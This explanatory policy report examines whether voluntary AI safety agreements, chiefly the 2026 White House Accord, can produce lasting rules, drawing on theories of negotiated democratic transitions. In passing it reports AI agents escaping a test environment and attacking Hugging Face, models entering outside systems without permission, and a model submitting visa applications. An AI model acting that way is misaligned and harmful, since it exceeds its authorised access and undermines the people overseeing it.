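# Can agreements among AI developers and governments create lasting safety rules without prior conditions?

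## The question and the background it needs

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made several safety agreements with governments. Most of the promises in them are voluntary. The latest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties, as Infosecurity Magazine pointed out.

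People disagree about whether agreements among AI developers and governments can produce lasting safety rules. One view is that they can, even if bargaining starts with no law, no shared values and no enforcement body. Companies, governments and civil society (advocacy groups, research institutes and other bodies outside business and government) would negotiate a pact, an agreement among a limited set of powerful actors that sets rules and protects the vital interests of each. They would keep to it because it suited them, and institutions would grow out of it. This view resembles a thesis about democratic transitions, which holds that an authoritarian regime and its opponents can negotiate a new political order without preconditions. That thesis does not cover AI, and a pact that helped to end a dictatorship is not proof that one among AI companies would hold.

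### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (called SpaceXAI in some reports), and all five signed the Accord. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, matters mostly because it sells the chips the others use for training. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

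It is unclear exactly which companies belong to the group. The Accord addresses companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that few companies train such models, while a great many deploy them. A bank that runs its customer service on Anthropic's Claude is a deployer but not a frontier developer. The boundary is also unclear in the voluntary scheme for government review of new models that the White House agreed with leading companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the scheme apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither phrase had a clear definition. The scheme also seems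 to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including those released by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three Chinese companies not far behind the American leaders.

There are few enough frontier developers to bring them all into one negotiation, which makes negotiating easier, but a deal made in Washington alone could not bind some of them.

### What a safety regime contains

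A safety regime consists of rules on developing and releasing AI, together with the bodies and routines that check and enforce them. A fairly full specification comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, who proposed five elements for American legislation:

- risk assessment requirements;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the kind of access that employees have;
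- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors;
- pacing, which means holding back the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

These rules differ a lot in how much they weaken a company's competitive position. A company that hires an auditor can keep developing AI at nearly full speed, but if it accepts a limit on that speed, it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Speed limits are therefore harder to negotiate.

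The Accord is on the less demanding side. Its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor (an outside body hired to check whether a company's safety controls work as stated) and oversight by a board committee. It does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. On 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed with the administration to hire their auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At that date, the Accord had rules and a timetable but still lacked many of the bodies and routines that would make it a safety regime.

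### Why a cautious company may not slow down alone

Suppose a frontier developer concludes that its next model needs six more months of testing. If it waits while its rivals release theirs, it loses customers and revenue, then perhaps investors and staff, and the public still gets an insufficiently tested model from another company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls this pattern a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives. Senior employees of several frontier developers also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a joint statement of July 2026, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They wanted governments to support a joint slowdown, and their statement does not measure how much a developer would lose by slowing down alone, but they were in a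 position to feel the pressure.

Amodei sorts his proposals by who must act. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and on its own. He says common limits on the rate of progress need coordination across the industry, and agreements with authoritarian states need governments. By November he reported that Anthropic had taken first steps towards voluntarily following his whole legislative framework, so the line between what a company can and cannot do alone is not fixed. Companies also sometimes act without waiting for each other. OpenAI paused part of its training after its own agents attacked another company in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A pause to repair one's own controls after a public failure is easier to justify to investors than an open-ended slowdown, which creates the greater competitive disadvantage.

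Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, because recruits and customers favour companies known for responsibility and competitors then copy them. He calls this the race to the top. He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. A cautious frontier developer therefore has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, not to fall behind.

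The pressure to race depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express described in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a race between two players. Four quantities determine which of four situations they end up in: the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. An agreement has most to offer in the Trust case, because both players already want to pause and only fear stands in the way. The newspaper's column applies the model to the United States and China, and applying it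 to rival companies is an analogy, though a close one. The column also notes that the larger the winner's advantage, the smaller the range of cases in which any agreement is rational.

All this assumes that the wish for caution is sincere, which some critics doubt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* went further and argued that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. These criticisms concern whom the rules would serve. They don't make agreement less likely, because a company that wants to protect its lead has, if anything, one more reason to sign.

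AI developers that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal among competitors to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on that theory on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay and the public endorsements that followed it. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object to the agreement, not to companies deciding individually to slow down. The case was still running in mid-November, and a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. AI companies had meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging",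 as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Competition therefore discourages each American frontier developer from slowing down alone, while the law may forbid them to slow down together.

### The main agreements and the summer of 2026

Four agreements make up most of the record so far:

- **July and September 2023, White House commitments:** The Biden administration obtained voluntary promises on safety testing, security and transparency from fifteen companies, seven in July and eight more in September.
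- **May 2024, Seoul commitments:** Sixteen companies from several countries promised at the AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level.
- **July 2025, EU Code of Practice:** The European Commission published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
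- **September 2026, the Accord:** Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls, external auditors and board oversight.

The EU code differs from the other agreements because the AI Act was already in force when companies had to decide whether to sign. It can therefore show only what voluntary rules add to an existing statute.

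Incidents in the summer of 2026 made the latest talks urgent. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems without permission during tests. The White House meeting on model review followed in August, Amodei's essay on 12 September and the Accord on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's answer to the failures. But the bargaining began before the incidents, since Trump had ordered officials to design the review scheme in June. The incidents more plausibly raised what each party thought it could lose.

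### What "prior condition" means

A prior condition is something that must exist before the bargaining starts for the parties to reach the agreement, comply with it or make it last. If the signatories of a pact hire an external auditor under its terms, the auditor is a result of the bargaining and not a prior condition, even if the pact would collapse without one.

Reaching, keeping and lasting are separate achievements, and each may have conditions of its own.

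- **Conditions for reaching an agreement.** Without them the parties never sign. Legal permission for competitors to discuss their pace of development is a candidate, at least for a joint slowdown: Amodei himself says that some forms of coordination will require government support.
- **Conditions for keeping it.** Without them the parties sign and then defect, which means that they break the agreement for private gain while others keep it. A way to see what rivals are doing inside their data centres may belong here.
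- **Conditions for making it last.** Here the parties comply for a while, but the agreement does not survive a new government, a new chief executive or a new competitor. Some would place in this group a legislature that is able and willing to turn voluntary commitments into binding law, a step called codification.

A signing ceremony shows only that the parties could reach an agreement. The six companies signed the Accord without needing an inspector, but they may well need one to trust each other to keep it.

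"Must" also does a lot of work in the definition. Write C for the condition and O for the outcome, say an agreement that lasts. C is strictly necessary if O never happens without it:

P(O | not C) = 0

C only raises the odds if O can happen without it but is likelier with it:

P(O | C) > P(O | not C) > 0

Something counts as a prior condition here only if lasting safety rules are impossible without it. Suppose that 5 per cent of pacts last where no enforcement body exists beforehand and 60 per cent last where one does (the figures are invented). An enforcement body would then not be a prior condition, because some pacts last without one, but anybody planning safety rules would be foolish not to want one first. Finding that lasting rules have no prior conditions would therefore not show that existing institutions are unimportant.

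The two questions also need different evidence. One lasting agreement made without C would show that C is not strictly necessary. Testing whether C raises the odds that an agreement lasts requires comparing many agreements, including failed ones. Four AI agreements in a little over three years are far too few for that, so much of the useful evidence has to come from older industries and from theory.

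If rivals agree only when each already prefers a compromise to open rivalry, that preference is itself a prior condition, so the claim that agreements need none contradicts itself. A narrower claim worth testing is that parties with an interest in a deal need no law, shared values or enforcement body beforehand. The Accord is a limited test of this claim because related laws already exist or are proposed. Crowell & Moring list state laws that already require transparency plans and incident reports, an Illinois requirement for safety audits, new Californian rules on validating AI auditors, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many of the Accord's principles. The Accord shows that frontier developers can agree on safety measures before any federal statute requires them, but it does not show whether they would have agreed with no law in force or in prospect.

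### The argument in four premises

The claim that bargaining can produce lasting safety rules without prior conditions breaks down into four premises.

1. **Rivals can agree with no conditions in place, because each prefers a compromise to open rivalry.** This is false wherever some essential party does better by racing, whatever the others do. *What counts as a pact* establishes which AI agreements are relevant. *The theory that negotiated change needs no preconditions* and *The case against relying on leaders' choices* then test the premise against the study of democratic transitions.
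2. **They will keep the agreement without an enforcer.** Four sections test this one, because it carries most of the weight: *When an agreement enforces itself*, *How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments*, *What the threat of law adds* and *How parties can check that others comply*.
3. **The agreement will grow into an institution.** An institution has to outlive the people who made the bargain and the circumstances that made it attractive. The test comes in *How a pact becomes a lasting institution*.
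4. **That institution will protect people who were not at the table.** *Who is at the table and who is left out* tests this, with smaller developers, users and the wider public in mind.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If rivals can agree and keep their word but no institution follows, they still have a truce, but it lasts only as long as the current chief executives and administration want it. The fourth premise can fail even when the other three are true, because an institution may run for decades in the interest of its founding members.

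## What counts as a pact

The standard definition of a pact comes from the study of dictatorships. *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), by the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, describes a pact as an explicit agreement among a select set of actors that defines or redefines the rules for exercising power. The parties base it on guarantees for each other's "vital interests" and need not explain or justify it in public.

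A vital interest is, roughly, something a party would rather break off talks than lose. Generals leaving office usually want safety from prosecution, while their opponents want the right to organise and stand in elections. Each side promises not to threaten the other's vital interests, even if it might have liked to, because otherwise there would be no deal.

Scholars who later compared dozens of negotiations needed a version that they could apply to every case in the same way, so they split the definition into four tests:

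1. The parties negotiate an agreement.
2. They include people who hold power and people who oppose them.
3. The agreement sets rules.
4. Each side guarantees the other's vital interests.

These scholars code a case as a failed attempt if one side signs and then withholds a guarantee. If both sides deliver their guarantees and so protect each other, but the rules are too weak to change the political order, they code it as a pact that did not lead to democracy.

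The four tests apply to AI agreements by analogy, and the analogy fits badly in one place, because a frontier developer is not an opposition party seeking to take over the government. The government can regulate the companies, while the companies control a technology the government wants and compete with each other. For AI it makes more sense to ask whether the parties are powerful and have conflicting interests. By that test, an agreement might be a pact between the government and the companies but not among the companies.

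### Pacts and similar arrangements

Several other arrangements look like pacts. The table compares who makes the commitment, what it covers and what happens if somebody breaks it.

| Arrangement | Who binds whom | To what | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact | Each party binds itself to the others | Shared rules, plus protection for each party's vital interests | The other parties stop keeping their side |
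| Company policy | A company binds itself | Whatever it has written, until it rewrites it | Reputation, and the trust of its own staff |
| Public pledge | Companies make a promise to the public, often with a government as host | Stated practices, usually in general terms | Embarrassment, and possibly a claim that the company misled its customers |
| Testing contract | A developer and a testing body bind each other | Access to a model, confidentiality, use of the results | The end of the arrangement, or legal remedies if a court can enforce it |
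| Jointly written regulation | Companies help to draft rules that a regulator then applies | Detailed duties that fill out a law | Closer scrutiny, or penalties under that law |
| Statute | A legislature binds everyone within its scope | Legal duties, whether or not a company agrees | Fines, court orders and sometimes criminal charges |

The EU Code of Practice belongs with jointly written regulation. Pacts are hardest to distinguish from public pledges, because both can involve the same people and the same signing ceremony. The parties to a pact can punish a breach by withdrawing something they had promised in return, while a company that breaks a pledge faces only criticism.

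The 2023 White House commitments were a pledge in this sense. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises under a president who had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure on the companies to ease. The incoming administration had promised the companies nothing that it could withdraw if they stopped keeping their commitments.

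### The text of the Accord

The Accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Its text carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes it at length. Alongside Trump, the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Each company promises four layers of control:

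1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it requires companies to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
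3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Somebody independent of the company makes the same check.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Infosecurity Magazine connects the wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

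The four layers are a sensible way to run a company, but the reports go only to the company's own directors. No layer requires a signatory to tell the government, the public or the other five companies what its auditor found. This is a serious gap if the Accord is to work as a pact, because the other parties cannot respond to a breach they don't know about.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they were committed to the controls whether or not the law required them. Crowell & Moring concludes that the Accord does not support immediate codification.

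The Accord sets no fines or other penalties, has no procedure for expelling a signatory, and gives nobody the authority to declare a breach. Trump did say that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive consumers. With or without the Accord, the commission could therefore act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit.

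The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to study how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Its first "action" came before the 15 October meeting. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced it to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Officials can evidently react when a signatory's model misbehaves, but they decide case by case, so a company considering whether to cut corners cannot look up the penalty in advance.

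### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for implementing the safety agreement. CNA quoted the White House statement, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* gave further details from it.

By 31 December 2026 the companies are to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor;
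- announce a roadmap and timetable for internal controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review its compliance with the Accord.

The companies agreed to hire auditors and committed to minimum standards, but they will only "aim" to convene their board committees. That is the weakest promise, and it concerns the only one of the four layers with authority over a chief executive. The timing is also a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. For at least that month, an auditor may have to work from each company's own idea of a good control. The signatories did stress the need for audit standards, and they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier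 Model Forum, an industry group.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord, which Semafor still calls nonbinding. Both descriptions seem fair. In September, critics complained to AP about vague, broad language, and it is hard to tell when a company's controls fall short of "robust". It is much easier to tell whether the company has hired an auditor by December 31, so the deadlines make some breaches visible, though they set no penalty for them.

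### What each side gave up

The companies gave up some money, a little freedom in how they organise themselves, and some secrecy, because an external auditor has to see things that a developer would normally keep to itself. But AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. All six except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, which included internal and external security testing.

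The companies did not agree to slow down. A company must fix any fault an auditor finds, but the Accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to delay a release or stop training in the meantime. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The government made no written concessions. The obvious candidate for an unwritten one is that the administration does not regulate the companies, which police themselves instead. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

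This reading is plausible, but Trump had already pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, so a promise not to regulate may have given the companies little they didn't already have. A president also cannot promise restraint on behalf of Congress, which is considering the FRONTIER Act, or of the states, several of which have already passed laws. The administration has not clearly ruled out legislation either. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

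On the other hand, the politics had changed over the summer. After the hacking incidents, and with opposition to data centres growing in both parties, the administration needed some answer to public fears. Without the Accord it might have faced more pressure to regulate, in which case its restraint was a real concession. The administration's response to a breach would indicate whether it was. If a company misses the auditor deadline and the administration then backs a binding rule it had previously resisted, that would suggest its restraint had been conditional on the companies' behaviour. If it does nothing, restraint was probably just its policy.

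### Is the Accord a pact?

There is a reasonable case that the agreement is a pact. A small group of powerful people met in one room and signed a document setting rules, which now have dates. The companies keep their freedom to develop AI, while the government keeps the investment boom and gains an answer to public concern. An unwritten promise of restraint would not rule this out, because O'Donnell and Schmitter allowed for pacts that the parties never justify in public.

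But that allowance needs limits. If unwritten restraint always counts as a guarantee, every voluntary scheme in a country without an AI statute becomes a pact, and the word is useless. There should be some evidence that the parties' promises depend on each other. In the Accord, the companies commit themselves whatever the law requires, and no company's promise is conditional on the other five keeping theirs or on anything the US government does. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the document as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, a description that fits a pledge.

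The case is even weaker among the companies. The Accord gives a cautious developer no protection against rivals that pull ahead. Companies could use the regular meetings to negotiate such protection, but Crowell & Moring warns that even meeting to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The Accord is therefore best classed as a public pledge that may also contain a limited pact between the government and the companies. This limits its value as evidence for the first premise, that rivals can agree because each prefers a compromise to open rivalry. The six companies did compromise on oversight, but their agreement did not change the rivalry between them.

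### The June 2026 order on review before release

The voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release began with an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. An unsigned blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), says the review period is up to 30 days and that the order also directs the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. On its face, the order is not a pact, because it is a president's instruction to his own officials and leaves developers free to refuse the review.

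According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after the order, and its chief executive met congressional leaders that same week. This was lobbying, and it does not show that OpenAI negotiated the terms of the order.

The scheme looks more like a pact from August onwards, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to settle how it would work. Nolan reported that the government kept the resulting rulebook private, but the 1986 definition does not require a pact to be public. The exchange is also easier to see than in the Accord. A developer shows officials a model before releasing it, which gives the government early warning of dangerous cyber capabilities. In return, if the period given in the blog post is right, the developer knows that the review will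 take no more than a month, and a predictable release date matters a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

So the August arrangement is closer to a pact between government and companies than the better-known Accord is, but its rules are weak. Because the review is voluntary, a bad result cannot by itself stop a release, and a company that refuses to take part loses little unless the government makes review compulsory.

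### Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

Older agreements cover similar matters. In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under them the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

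These agreements meet most of the criteria. The parties negotiated them, both sides are powerful, and each side protects something it cares about. The developer protects its secrets, and the government protects its early view of dangerous capabilities. The agreements fall short on rules, because they are fairly informal testing contracts that settle how a test takes place but not what a developer may build or release. The British institute also said when it was founded that it was not a regulator.

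Each of these agreements is also between one company and one government. Anthropic promised the American institute access to its models, but Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other nothing. If one company withdrew, it would break no promise to the other, which would have to decide for itself whether it could accept the disadvantage of continuing to submit its models.

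## The theory that negotiated change needs no preconditions

The idea that negotiated change needs no preconditions comes from transition theory, which explains how authoritarian regimes give way to democracy. Its founders argued against the common view that a country needs the right kind of society before it can be democratic.

The best-known version of the view that democracy has preconditions is *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, published in 1959 by the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. He looked for the sources of stable democracy outside politics, in values, social institutions and historical events. He compared countries by wealth, urbanisation and education, and found that stable democracies tended to score higher. He concluded that a richer country is more likely to stay democratic.

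### Rustow's reply

Dankwart Rustow, a political scientist who had studied Sweden and Turkey, thought Lipset had answered the wrong question. In *Transitions to Democracy* (1970), he separated what makes democracy possible from what makes it thrive. Lipset's figures came from established democracies and non-democracies, so they couldn't show whether prosperous, educated citizens make better democrats or whether democratic governments spend more on schools and growth.

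Rustow also pointed out that the United States in 1820, France in 1870 and Sweden in 1890 would each have failed at least one of the usual tests of the preconditions for democracy, while Nazi Germany and Kuwait ranked suspiciously high. Rustow (1971) worked out the Swedish figures in *Sweden's Transition to Democracy*. In 1900, a few years before its main suffrage reform, Sweden was behind the stable Latin American dictatorships of the 1950s in urbanisation, telephones per head and enrolment in secondary and higher education.

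These cases show that a country can become democratic without being rich, which refutes only the strictest reading of Lipset. He wrote that wealth improves a country's chances of being democratic, and it may still help a great deal, especially in sustaining democracy.

Rustow's own model has one background condition and three phases, which must come in order.

The background condition is national unity, which for Rustow meant that nearly all citizens must take for granted which political community they belong to. They need not be patriotic or share opinions. Democracy needs this unity because it is rule by temporary majorities, and rulers and policies can change freely only if the borders and the body of citizens stay the same. Rustow thought it made no difference when or how a country had become united.

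The next stage is a long, inconclusive struggle between entrenched groups over something that matters deeply to them. In Sweden, farmers and later the lower middle class and workers fought an alliance of officials, landowners and industrialists over tariffs, taxes, military service and the vote. Rustow considered this struggle indispensable and cited Turkey as evidence. Turkey's rulers introduced multi-party politics after 1945 without such a fight. The party that won the 1950 election gradually returned to authoritarian practices, and a military coup followed in 1960.

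The struggle ends when a small circle of leaders decides to compromise. In 1907 Swedish leaders settled on votes for all men combined with proportional representation. Conservatives preferred the old system, which tied the vote to wealth. Liberals and Socialists wanted majority elections, which would have given them more power. Neither side believed in the result, but the Conservatives had concluded that universal suffrage was coming anyway and wanted what they called "guarantees" to soften it. One of them, Gustaf Axel Berg, warned that if they delayed, they would get universal suffrage without guarantees.

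In the last phase, habituation, politicians and voters get used to the rules. People who have to live with a disappointing compromise often come to think better of it. Competition helps too, because parties choose their leaders and voters choose between parties, and Rustow thought both choices favour politicians who sincerely believe in democracy. Twenty years later, the Swedish leaders who had merely put up with democracy had retired or died, and believers had replaced them. Each problem the new rules solve makes people more willing to use them on the next one. An obvious early failure can be fatal, and Lipset came close to agreeing when he wrote in *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* that new democracies need above all to be effective, particularly in economic matters. Rustow thought the whole transition takes at least a generation.

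"No preconditions" overstates Rustow's claim, because he required national unity from the start. In his study of Sweden, he added that the prior existence of liberal and constitutional procedures was "a helpful, maybe an essential, precondition". Sweden had protected press freedom by law since the eighteenth century, so campaigners for the vote could publish, meet and petition the king. But Rustow firmly rejected the need for prior agreement on democratic values, because in Sweden that agreement came afterwards.

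### Splits and stalemate

O'Donnell and Schmitter built on Rustow's interest in leaders. Their work is the main source of the contingent-choice view, that outcomes depend more on what leaders decide in the moment than on social or economic structure. Schmitter's *Reflections on 'Transitology'* traces the view's two principles, uncertainty and agency, to Machiavelli. When the old rules are collapsing and nobody has agreed on new ones, politicians don't know which groups will support them, and a bold or foolish decision can have more effect than it would in ordinary times.

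The theory has four groups of actors. Inside the regime, hard-liners believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue, while soft-liners have come to think that the regime will need some kind of electoral legitimacy. Soft-liners may at first have been just as willing as hard-liners to use repression, according to O'Donnell and Schmitter, quoted by Biekart (2015) in *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change*. Outside the regime, moderates will accept a deal that leaves the old elite some protection, and radicals will not. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, points out that O'Donnell's original scheme also had an opportunistic opposition of former supporters who turned against the regime late and had no serious commitment to democracy.

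Attitudes to risk help explain who bargains. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski described soft-liners and moderates as averse to risk, and hard-liners and radicals as insensitive to it. For a soft-liner, the benefit of joining a move towards reform also depends on how many others join, because the move succeeds only if enough members of the ruling group take part.

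A transition usually starts with a split in the regime. Soft-liners ease repression, the opposition uses the new freedom to organise, and the two sides test each other's strength. Leaders who begin a transition often expect to control it. Mainwaring cites President Banzer of Bolivia, who began moving towards elections in November 1977 but did not think he was beaten. A bargain becomes attractive once both sides realise that neither can win outright.

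A small calculation shows why. Suppose that victory is worth 10 to either side, defeat 0 and a compromise 5, and that fighting costs each side 2 whatever happens (the numbers are invented). A side with probability *p* of winning expects this from a fight:

10*p* − 2

A side does better to compromise if it expects less than 5 from fighting, which means if its chance of winning, *p*, is below 0.7. Two evenly matched sides each expect 3 from fighting, so both settle. If the regime thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 6 and fights on. Neither side has to like the other or believe in democracy, but each has to judge its chances realistically, because two evenly matched sides will fight if both think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning.

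O'Donnell and Schmitter concluded that democracy is "produced by stalemate and dissensus rather than by prior unity and consensus". The political scientist Michael McFaul later summed up this literature in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2002), before arguing that most post-communist countries did not fit it. He notes that its contributors thought a pact improved the odds of a successful transition but was not necessary. In the most common route, soft-liners set the terms themselves.

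### What the pacts do

In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, pacts that help democracy do three things:

- **They limit the agenda.** The parties agree to leave certain questions alone, above all private property. If a new majority could seize factories or break up the country, hard-liners would have every reason to stage a coup.
- **They share the benefits.** Each side gets a proportionate part of what the change brings. The parties might trade the date of the first election against clemency for officials, for example.
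- **They restrict outsiders.** Radicals and mass movements stay away from the table, at a cost to them that *Who is at the table and who is left out* takes up.

Agenda limits matter because some disputes are much harder to settle than others. McFaul, drawing on the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, argues that parties are more likely to reach irreconcilable positions when they cannot divide the stakes or reverse the outcome. Rustow had similarly observed that people can always split the difference on wages or taxes, but there is no halfway point between French and Flemish as an official language.

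Przeworski added a reason why self-interested parties might design fair institutions. Suppose that under winner-takes-all rules the winner of an election gets 10 and the loser gets 0, while with checks and balances the winner gets 6 and the loser 4. A party that is sure of winning wants winner-takes-all. A party that has no idea how strong it will be follows the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case. It compares 0 with 4 and chooses checks and balances. If all the parties are equally ignorant, they all make the same choice. The argument weakens once any party can predict its strength, for example from a good opinion poll.

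The sociologists John Higley and Michael Burton argued in 1989 that regimes stay unstable, swinging between authoritarian and democratic forms, as long as a country's national elites are divided. Stability comes when those elites unite around common rules of conduct. In an elite settlement, hostile factions unite fairly suddenly by negotiating over their most basic disputes. Such unity is historically rare. On this account, a signed agreement doesn't show that rivals have united, because they may have signed while still intending to destroy each other at the next opportunity.

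### Spain, 1976 to 1978

Spain is the standard example of a negotiated transition. General Francisco Franco, who had ruled since winning the civil war of 1936–39, died in November 1975. In July 1976 King Juan Carlos, Franco's chosen successor as head of state, appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez was a soft-liner with excellent credentials, having run the regime's only legal political movement. Hard-liners had support in the army. The main opposition parties were the Socialists under Felipe González and the Communists under Santiago Carrillo. The Communists had a radical reputation but behaved as moderates. The armed Basque separatists of ETA rejected the whole process.

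The opposition could call big strikes, but it couldn't overthrow a government that had the army behind it. The government could arrest strikers, but it had little hope of joining the European Community as a dictatorship. Over the next two years the two sides made a series of deals:

1. **November 1976.** Franco's parliament voted by 425 to 59 for a law that replaced it with an elected one. Its members got a reform that followed the regime's own legal procedures, with no purge, and an electoral system that would favour thinly populated and mostly conservative provinces.
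2. **April 1977.** Suárez legalised the Communist Party, against fierce opposition in the army. The Communists accepted the monarchy and its flag.
3. **October 1977.** An amnesty law freed political prisoners and also protected the dictatorship's officials from prosecution.
4. **October 1977.** The government and the main parties in parliament signed the Moncloa Pacts, named after the prime minister's residence.
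5. **1978.** A committee of seven members of parliament, from Franco's former minister Manuel Fraga to a Communist, drafted a constitution. Voters approved it in December.

The Moncloa Pacts came four months after the first free election, in which Suárez's party fell about ten seats short of a majority. Inflation was about 26 per cent. The left agreed to limit wage rises to about 22 per cent and to accept tighter credit and public spending, which meant a real loss for many of its voters. In return, the government promised tax reform, more money for unemployment benefit and schools, and wider civil liberties. Fraga's party signed the economic part but not the political one. The trade unions did not sign, although their members would bear the wage limit. The Communist-led Workers' Commissions supported the pacts, while the Socialist union was hostile at first.

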